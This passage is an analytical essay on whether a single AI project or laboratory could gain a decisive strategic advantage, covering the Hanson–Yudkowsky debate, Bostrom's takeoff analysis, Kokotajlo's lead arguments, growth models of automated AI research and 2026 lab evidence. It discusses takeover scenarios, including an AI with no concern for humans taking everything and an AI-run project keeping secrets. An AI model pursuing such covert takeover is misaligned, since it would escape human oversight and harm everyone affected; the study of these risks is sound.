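Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also expected AI projects to be poor at sharing, because in 2008 they had very little in common. But the leading laboratories now train similar kinds of neural network on similar chips, so a method one discovers is often useful to the rest. Diffusion is the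 spread of an innovation to rivals through trade, imitation, staff movement, publication or theft. On this point, Hanson's factors favour it more strongly than they did when he wrote.

### How much of its own progress a group makes

Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that a firm like UberTool would fail. If the outside world has a thousand times as many brains as the firm, the firm will not beat it with a 50% rise in productivity that leads to a further 10% and then 1%. Those three gains compound to 67%, which would raise a firm's share of the world's work from 0.1% to 0.17%.

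His point about outside suppliers applies to research too, since most of the progress a group uses comes from elsewhere. If a group makes 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% better at its own work raises its overall rate of progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought a gain of this size would be too small to notice, because companies and universities routinely waste more than 10% of their scientists' potential by putting obstacles in their way.

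If the share is 20%, the same internal improvement raises overall progress by 10%, and if it is 80%, by 40%. Further gains depend on how much of this one feeds back into the group's own work. Suppose, generously, that every 1% rise in overall progress makes the group's researchers 2% more productive. Each gain then leads to another that is *k* times as large, where *k* is twice the share.

| Share of progress made inside | First gain in overall progress | *k* | Total gain after all rounds |
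|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.51% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.4 | 16.7% |
| 80% | 40% | 1.6 | no limit |

With this feedback, growth becomes explosive once the group makes more than half of its own progress. But if the feedback is ten times weaker, as in the example of the writer's software, *k* at an 80% share is only 0.16 and the gains stop at about 48%. Even a group that made all of its own progress would gain 62.5% and then level off. A private takeoff therefore requires both that most of the relevant work happens inside the group and that improvements make the group much better at finding further improvements.

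Yudkowsky thought an AI system could have both. UberTool can bring more work inside only by hiring people, who take years to train and whom other firms also want. An AI system could copy itself and give the copies the work that outsiders used to do, so it would do a larger share of the work itself as it improved. Hanson's comparison does not remove this difference, which applies most clearly to thinking and programming. The AI would still get its chips and electricity from outside unless it had something like the molecular factories described above.

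### Dreams of autarky

Hanson thought that people who picture such independence are making an old mistake. In his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", he argued that futurists keep expecting new technologies to be far more self-sufficient than existing ones. His examples included space colonies that need nothing from Earth, Drexler's factories, AI programs that work without relying on other software, and small groups whose sudden progress lets them take over everything. He suspected that people still imagine their future home as the small, largely self-sufficient tribe in which humans evolved. He noted that self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build than ones in space, yet nobody seemed likely to build them soon.

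Hanson wrote that a small group could take over in this way only if progress in its field depended only on advances in that field, the group could keep producing those advances at will, and progress in that field were enough to take over the world. He granted that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but said that small groups that trade are improving too and remain far more capable.

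Even if people tend to imagine self-sufficiency, a particular case of it may be real. A group that wanted secrecy might also accept being less efficient than rivals that trade, as countries do when they make their own weapons. The important question is how much efficiency it would lose. Yudkowsky replied that manufacturing might become more local, as computing had. Special-purpose hardware can be much faster and sending information is very cheap, yet the typical computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. That was a reasonable description of computing in 2008, but the example now supports Hanson, because people have since moved much of their heaviest computing, including nearly all advanced AI, to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

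In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, whose factories Hanson had criticised, pointed out that developing AI consists of many research and engineering tasks. People could automate these one by one, using some AI systems to design, train and test others. AI would then improve faster and faster without needing an independent agent that rewrites itself to pursue its own long-term aims. Drexler expected the result to be a wide range of AI services, each doing a limited job, with some developing new services. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly object to treating AI as something like a separate, highly autonomous species.

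If Drexler is right, there might be no single agent to take over the world, but one company could still gain a large lead. It could own a full set of AI research services, keep the best for itself and use them to make better ones. This is UberTool's plan with automated staff. The danger would then come mainly from whoever directed the services. Companies may also combine the separate services into agents, because customers have reasons to want systems that can carry out a long project without supervision.

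### Races that people create by expecting them

Hanson also worried, in "Total Tech Wars", that anyone can describe a new technology as a race or a war, because every new technology helps some people more than others. If a group believes that its opponents will accept nothing short of total victory, it will refuse to trade with them and put everything into winning. The opponents then have to do the same, so the belief becomes true. He thought such a war was possible, and gave the example of software emulations of human brains. If one group made the last necessary breakthrough when computers were already cheap enough to run emulations for far less than a human wage, it could become enormously rich. If it also thought it was in a total war, it might turn the breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage. If computers were still expensive at that point, emulations would gradually replace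 human workers as prices fell.

Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing three situations:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can win outright, even if no one shares technology.
- A leader can win if groups keep their technology to themselves, but not if they share it.
- Progress comes in such large jumps that a group may be able to take over the world after one more discovery, even if everyone has shared everything until then.

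Expectations can create a winner only in the second situation, where he placed nanotechnology. He placed AI in the third. There, he argued, an AI with no concern for humans would take everything, because it would gain much more that way than from trade, which offered only modest gains. Hanson replied that this would make AI unlike any earlier technology, and that the claim needed a very good argument of its own. He found it hardest to believe that an AI might double its abilities in something like an hour, which is much less than one team's usual lead over another or the time others need to react.

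The two men were thus disagreeing mainly about speed, and Hanson's worry about self-fulfilling races applies whichever of them is right. He noted that AI projects that announce plans to take over the world may provoke a serious conflict even if they cannot carry out those plans. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar point about governments in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They warn that an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the first state to build AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would itself endanger the United States. They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient to help the country withstand a rival's lead.

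Hanson has kept his main position. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that studies the future of AI, he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. In a 2023 restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, he expected the world economy to go through a roughly decade-long transition at some point in the next few centuries. After that, the economy might double every few months or faster, instead of every 15 years. He put the probability of a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI at much less than 1%, because it requires too many unlikely things to happen together. One system must find a far faster way to improve itself than any before it, and the method must keep working over a wide range of tasks and a huge range of ability. The system must also become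 an agent, and its goals must change radically.

That last condition concerns what the AI would want, so the figure is not Hanson's estimate of how likely it is that an AI *could* take over. Under his own forecast, leads would also matter more than they do now. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a country three months behind an otherwise equal rival is about 1% poorer. If both economies doubled every three months, the same delay would leave it with half as much as its rival, and an eight-month delay would leave it with less than a sixth. Technology would have to spread much faster for rivals to stay as close as they are today.

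### When diffusion closes a lead

A RAND study, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, works out when an early lead in AGI fades and when it grows. Sytsma modelled a leading and a following economy and tracked the gaps between them. One gap is in the quality of their AI, *x*, and another is in how widely they use it, *z*, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start has ended, and if there are enough chips, the gaps change as follows (with some of the symbols simplified):

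d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *bz*

The numbers *a* and *b* give the rate at which each gap would change by itself. When *a* is negative, technology spreads to the follower faster than the leader can build on its lead. At *a* = −0.14, for example, the gap would halve in about five years. When *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader make further improvements, so the gap grows faster as it widens. *β* measures how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and *ρ* measures how much improving the AI increases its use.

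Both gaps close if *a* + *b* is less than zero and *ab* is greater than *βρ*. This means the forces that shrink the two gaps have to be stronger than the loop in which use improves the technology and better technology leads to more use. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *b* are both −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The follower catches up because 0.0625 is greater than 0.005. In another, *a* and *b* are both −0.2, but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. The lead grows even though technology still leaks quickly, because 0.04 is less than 0.81.

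A chip shortage can slow the leader, because it can run only as much AI as its hardware allows. But the shortage may also protect the lead. If the leader earns more and spends the money on data centres, it can run more AI, learn from that and earn more again, while the poorer follower cannot afford to keep up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations covering 20 years, with values chosen at random from wide ranges and head starts of three months to two years. The gaps tended to close in about 21% of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. These shares aren't estimates of probability, because they depend on the ranges chosen. The range for *a* ran from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed that the technology gap would grow faster as it widened, and none of those could converge. More than half of the rest did converge. The top of the range is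 also generous, because Sytsma based it on estimates of how much automation could speed up AI research. A constant speed-up would widen the gap at a constant rate, whereas in the equation the rate increases with the gap.

The length of the head start had little effect on whether the follower caught up. When investment responded quickly, the gaps closed in 20.4% of simulations with a three-month head start and 21.6% with a two-year one. The longer head start did raise the share of simulations reaching a hundredfold difference, from 45.8% to 62%. These results follow partly from the equations, in which the size of a gap never affects whether it tends to grow or shrink. Real followers might try harder as they fell further behind, which Sytsma notes would make some growing gaps level off.

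Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response combined tight controls on advanced chips with measures to slow the building of new infrastructure. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases when *a* was negative, but in only 12% when *a* was positive. Even when *a* was positive, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. That is quick for an economy, but it would give opponents far more time to respond than Yudkowsky's week.

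The study is about income. It leaves out alliances and military force, and assumes that people can control their AI. But its equations help to show what UberTool, or an AI working in secret, would give up. A developer needs users to learn from wide use of its technology, and customers to earn the extra income that pays for data centres. A secret developer would have few of either, so *β* and *ρ* would be close to zero and it would have little new income to invest, but less of its technology would leak. Perfect secrecy might stop its lead from shrinking, and a steady lead could be enough for a system like Alder that can build a decisive weapon before its rival catches up. But the lead would grow only if the developer's own research sped itself up. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, only 82 did so without that kind of research, and all 82 relied on wide use of the technology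 or on reinvested income.

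## A laboratory that automates its own research

An AI company's research could speed itself up, because the company's product can do some of the research. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one project could go through that process alone and end up in control. He compares the leading project's head start with the duration of its takeoff. If the takeoff is shorter than the head start, the first project becomes superintelligent before the second begins its own takeoff. If it is much longer, several projects go through takeoff at the same time.

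Bostrom therefore thought it very unlikely that two projects would be close enough to go through a fast takeoff (days at most) at the same time. He thought a slow takeoff (decades or more) would almost certainly involve several projects, and a moderate one could involve one or several.

To see how long leads usually last, he looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | Approximate gap between the two countries |
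|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months |

He concluded that leads of a few months to a few years are typical for technology of this importance. Followers often had help from spies and published research, and merely knowing that something works encourages others to build it. But all six races involved large machines, and a lead in pure ideas is harder to see. British government cryptographers had discovered the main ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, by the early 1970s. Academics who were unaware of this secret work published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

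A project run by an AI might keep secrets better than one run by humans. Bostrom pointed out that a rival would find no disgruntled staff to hire or bribe, as long as no part of the AI works against the whole.

The shape of the takeoff matters too. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts a year, with the first project starting six months before its rival. The first project improves gradually for nine months, then passes the "crossover", after which, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, most of the work of improving the AI comes from the AI itself. Three months later, in month 12, it has a strong superintelligence. Its rival reaches the crossover only in month 15. Although the two takeoffs overlap for half a year, the leader could still act while its rival was at an early stage.

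### Whether progress comes in a jump

Christiano doubts that any project would get so far ahead. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because many people are trying and it is easier to build. That earlier system will already be valuable and widely used, so the first superintelligence would arrive in a world full of systems nearly as good.

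People who expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities often point to human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so a large and easy improvement could go unused for a long time. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities and would probably find such an improvement early, while it was still small.

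In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter that Grace hosted, Christiano agreed that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also described how a jump could happen without a sudden invention. If AI research capacity suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% of them when measured by their new value. This could happen only if people did not see the change coming. He thought it fairly unlikely overall, and said that clearer communication and decision-making could substantially reduce the chance.

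Even if Christiano is right about continuity, a single project might still take over the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the forecasting group AI Futures Project, started from Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that one project could take over such a world at 30% or more.

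Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology has often been enough to defeat everyone else. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should give the same advantage. Leads of that length are common in technology. A company could maintain one by using everything its rivals publish and publishing nothing itself, so it would not have to out-invent the rest of the world. He also expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because people would still take as long to change jobs or infiltrate an organisation.

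About a year and a half later, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 90 secret ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If the rival's pace then rises tenfold, to 300 ideas a year, the same gap of 90 ideas puts it less than four months behind.

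Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If each car accelerates under its own power, like a project that finds all its own ideas, and one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows but the gap remains three seconds. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, as when most ideas are public, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. Keeping a three-year lead through a fast but widely shared takeoff would then be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

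After his correction, it again matters how much of its own progress a group makes. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. That route relies more on political influence than on technology.

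A reader asked whether a lead in the number of ideas might matter more than a lead in time, and Kokotajlo said maybe. Both matter, because the lead in ideas determines how much better the leader's designs are, and the lead in time determines how long the leader has to build them.

### The software loop

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how one laboratory might come to make most of its own progress. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an "intelligence explosion" as a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and compresses years of progress into months or less.

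As AI systems get better at research, they add to the laboratory's effective workforce. This larger workforce produces better and cheaper AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a laboratory can put an improved model to work almost at once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. The software loop is therefore the part of AI progress closest to Yudkowsky's factory without suppliers. It still needs chips and electricity, but not necessarily more of them with each cycle.

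The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tests, a model produced about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues say the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. Their estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than current systems.

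Four problems could slow or stop the loop. First, research may bring diminishing returns, because good ideas become harder to find and extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. Second, the laboratory may run short of computing power for experiments or data for training. Third, some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. Fourth, some steps take time however many researchers there are. Training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more.

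The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, laboratories have partly escaped this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Much of AI research can work the same way, since an AI can change some code and quickly measure the effect, but biology experiments are often slower and their results less certain. In a theoretical model by Davidson and colleagues, hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation of both software and hardware research spreads fast enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate. To save training time, laboratories can repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, though it isn't clear how far this can go.

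Diminishing returns are the friction that researchers have measured most, and the measurements use an equation from the economics of innovation.

### When growth accelerates

Let *A* be the quality of a laboratory's software, which is easiest to think of as the amount of research that its AI can do per chip. Let *L* be the total research labour. The equation is

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1 − β).

The left side is the speed at which the software improves, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is how much progress extra researchers add when working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, but if it is below 1, they produce less than twice as much because they get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

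When humans do the research, *L* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, *L* depends on the software itself. If *C* is the computing power available for research, then *L* = *CA*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β).

If *C* stays fixed, the pattern of growth depends on the exponent *p* = 1 + λ − β. Savings in a bank account grow exponentially, with a *p* of 1, because twice the savings earn twice the interest. Grace asked why anyone should expect intelligence to explode when invested money just grows steadily. A possible answer is that intelligence would explode only if *p* were above 1, so that twice the capability produced more than twice the improvement.

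The exponent *p* is above 1 when λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues state the same condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Toby Ord, whose work comes up below, uses *r* for the exponent called *p* here.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *p* is 1.39. With these values, each time the software doubles in quality, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Based on recent progress in training efficiency, they assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. The next three would take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After about 17 months, progress would be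 more than ten times as fast as it is now. If β were 1.6, each doubling would instead take about 15% longer than the last.

The 17-month figure illustrates what the central estimates imply, and those estimates are weak. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for *r* includes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for the amount of research. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, while economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. One possible reason is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make *r* too high. Setting λ to 1 while keeping *r* the same would lower *p* to 1.28 and lengthen the 17 months to about 23.

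The illustration also holds only if *r* stays above 1 while the software improves about 360-fold. *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. However, most of the estimates of *r* may be too low, because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training and treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one exceptional one, gains in ability would be worth more than the equation implies.

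### A three-month lead

The exponent determines what happens to a lead. Suppose two laboratories with equal computing power fully automate their research and follow the same path three months apart, with no leaks. Software quality starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of sixfold a year, close to the pace that Chan and colleagues used.

At *p* = 1, growth stays at sixfold a year, so the leader is always about 1.6 (6^(3/12)) times as good as its rival. At *p* = 1.5, the leader's quality after *t* years is 1/(1 − 0.896*t*)², and the rival's is given by the same formula with *t* reduced by a quarter of a year.

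| Months since the leader started | Leader (*p* = 1.5) | Rival (*p* = 1.5) | Leader's advantage at *p* = 1.5 | Leader's advantage at *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 6 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.0-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 9 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 2.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 12 | 92 | 9.3 | 10-fold | 1.6-fold |

If we count from the rival's start instead, the leader's advantage is 2.8-fold after six months and 10-fold after nine. The rival reaches each level exactly three months after the leader, but by the end of the year three months is enough time for a tenfold improvement.

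The result is sensitive to *p*. If *p* is 1.39, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the advantage is 3.2-fold after 12 months instead of 10-fold, and reaches about ninefold after another three months.

Even a tenfold advantage in *A* falls far short of control of the world. It lets the leader do ten times as much AI research on the same number of chips. A rival with ten times as many chips could do the same amount, and so could ten laboratories that pooled their work. The advantage also doesn't show what the extra research would discover. Ten times as much research on a weapon helps little if the weapon is impossible or the first design was already good enough.

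Physical work adds another limit. Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems far better than humans might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. With a three-month lead, the hypothetical Alder would finish its fleet just as its rival got the design, however high *p* was. It would do better only if its research advantage gave it something quicker to build, or a defence that its rival could not work out in time.

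### How short each round can get

At *p* = 1.5, the leader's software becomes infinitely good after 13.4 months. Any equation of this form with *p* above 1 reaches infinity at a finite date, but hardly anyone takes that date literally. The usual reason is that the software would reach some limit first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives another reason, which applies even if the software can improve without limit.

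The equation treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately helps to produce the next. A real laboratory works in rounds, in which it designs a change, trains a model, tests it and puts it to work. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. If every round takes at least a day, at most 365 fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite by any particular date.

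Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into that time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

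Ord proved that an explosion to infinity in finite time requires generation times that shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite, and gains that add up to infinity. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the total time is infinite, so there is no such explosion even if each generation brings an enormous improvement. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and even shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough.

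Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are extremely short, such as when an AI rewrites the software that connects it to its tools, but these affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Improving the main training of a model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print advanced chips takes decades. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened generation times towards some minimum, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

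For two laboratories, this sequence would limit the leader's advantage. Suppose growth in the example above speeds up until it is ten times its original rate and then stays there. Once both laboratories are growing at that rate, the leader's advantage settles at 6^2.5, or about 88-fold, compared with 1.6-fold at the original rate. When the leader's software levels off, the rival catches up within about three months, assuming that it meets the same limit. The leader can therefore make its advantage permanent only if it stops the rival before then, and only if the rival has not sabotaged it first.

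Generation time also makes it possible to measure a lead more usefully. If each new generation takes three months to train, a laboratory that is three months ahead is one generation ahead. If a generation takes a week, the same laboratory is 13 generations ahead. With a doubling in each generation, its advantage is twofold in the first case and 8,000-fold in the second. Ord suggests that governments might require laboratories to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and later training on tasks with checkable answers.

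His result doesn't make a rapid takeoff safe. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year. He also warns that AI that improves itself could widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

### Thorstad's objections and the shortage of computing power

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea that self-improvement would bring accelerating growth. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argued that few things have kept growing faster than exponentially for long, so anyone who predicts such growth needs unusually strong evidence. He thought the arguments from Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers fell well short of that.

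One of his reasons is that ideas become harder to find. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This shows that diminishing returns are real, but not that they would outweigh the gains from self-improvement. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose roughly a millionfold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their numbers could have grown far more than 18-fold. The comparison somewhat overstates the potential of self-improvement, because chipmakers also spent enormous sums on factories. Still, it shows why the rate at which ideas become harder to find has to be compared with the rate at which each idea adds to the workforce, as *r* does.

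Thorstad also argued that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources people put into it. In chess, for example, exponential increases in computing power have brought only roughly linear gains in playing strength. Ord shows that this depends on the choice of scale. Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, which is logarithmic, so a steady rise means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The objection is therefore inconclusive without a scale that measures what matters here, such as how much useful research an AI can do. Curves that show accelerating capability have the same problem. Ord notes that some popular measures could go to infinity without the AI surpassing humans in general. For example, an infinite score for the length of computer task an AI can complete would mean only that it never fails at tasks of that kind.

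Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because computing power might be one. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 1,000 test runs a month. If it replaces its staff with ten times as many AI researchers, each researcher has a tenth as many tests. They may choose better tests and learn more from the results, but they can't run more of them. More efficient software would let the laboratory run more tests on the same computers, but not if it also uses the efficiency to build a more powerful model and a useful test has to grow in proportion to that model.

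Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for evidence on this in data from AI companies. Chan and colleagues interpret the results to mean that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they do. Small experiments can be misleading because some methods work well only in large models. But researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions.

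If computing power is the bottleneck, a laboratory's lead depends less on the quality of its AI researchers and more on how many chips it has. To get further ahead, it must buy more chips than its rivals, and a secret developer has little new income to buy them with. A compute bottleneck would therefore undermine the claim that an AGI could take over without relying on the wider economy, even if one company still won in the end. A private takeoff is conceivable because software might keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, and a compute bottleneck could prevent that.

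### Evidence from the laboratories in late 2026

AI systems already do a lot of the work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The systems still can't do some of the work. OpenAI's GPT-6, for instance, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

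AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains are not yet large enough for progress to accelerate without more human labour or computing power, though they think the newest systems are probably getting close.

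In October 2026, Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and greater investment in its organisation.

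The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He was using the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than a laboratory running itself. Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research labour just to keep progressing at its old rate, and AI may be supplying that labour. AI may also help a company release models more often without making each one a bigger advance. The October report is better evidence about acceleration because it compared progress with an earlier trend, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a success.

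Forecasters have meanwhile moved towards earlier dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Previously, even the project's forecaster who expected it soonest had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The project's forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is weaker support than a measured rise in the rate of progress. The estimate concerns a different laboratory from the one in Google DeepMind's report, so it neither confirms nor refutes that report.

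Even if that date comes early, the gap between laboratories at the time is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download were about four months behind the best private ones, and rival companies have sometimes reached the same major result within days of each other. Four months is close to the lead in the worked example. A lead of that size would matter little if AI research continued at its present pace, but it could matter a great deal if *p* turned out to be well above 1 and generation times fell to weeks. Outsiders might not notice this acceleration immediately, because laboratories use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring regular reports on how much of the research AI is doing and how fast the software is improving.

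## Two AI companies refute the same hypothesis, October 2026

In October 2026, internal AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly any computer could solve a certain kind of puzzle. Theoretical computer scientists had built on it since 1999. The case tests the assumption that a single AGI would have a lead over its rivals, because two competing companies' models solved the same problem. It also bears on production, because the models needed only data centres.

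The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of some yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each with up to three ways to satisfy it. Someone planning a dinner might require "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carla" and also "leave out Ann, or invite Dev, or invite Carla". The question is whether any guest list meets every condition. Checking one list is easy, but *n* possible guests allow 2^*n* lists. With 100 guests there are about 10^30 lists, and a machine that checked a billion billion lists a second could need 40,000 years.

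Faster methods avoid most of that work. The fastest one before October took roughly 1.307^*n* steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. Ignoring constant factors, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need seven minutes for 100 guests, but more than five million years for 200.

1.307^*n* equals 2^(0.386*n*). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, conjectured that the number in front of *n* can't be brought arbitrarily close to zero, meaning that for some *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Many other results depended on this. For example, if the hypothesis was true, then finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another also had to take exponential time.

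OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(*Kn* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, where *K* is a constant, times a much less important factor. As *n* grows, the number multiplying *n* in the exponent shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below any positive constant *c*, so the hypothesis is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true. They now need a new supporting argument.

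### How independent the two results were

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26, and Anthropic posted its paper within a day, while it was still October 26 in California. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

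Anthropic's paper describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. Fortnow gives the order of release but does not discuss independence, so the main evidence for it is Anthropic's description of its own private work. The timing supports Anthropic's claim, because it published a paper with 92 references and a formal proof only hours after OpenAI's announcement. That would have left very little time to copy the idea and write it up, even with AI doing the writing.

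The date of OpenAI's discovery is less certain. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss 2026) also gives October 16, but OpenAI's manuscript is dated October 25. OpenAI published hundreds of other mathematical results on October 6 and would probably have included this one if it had been ready. If it wasn't ready by then, the two companies made their discoveries within about ten days of each other.

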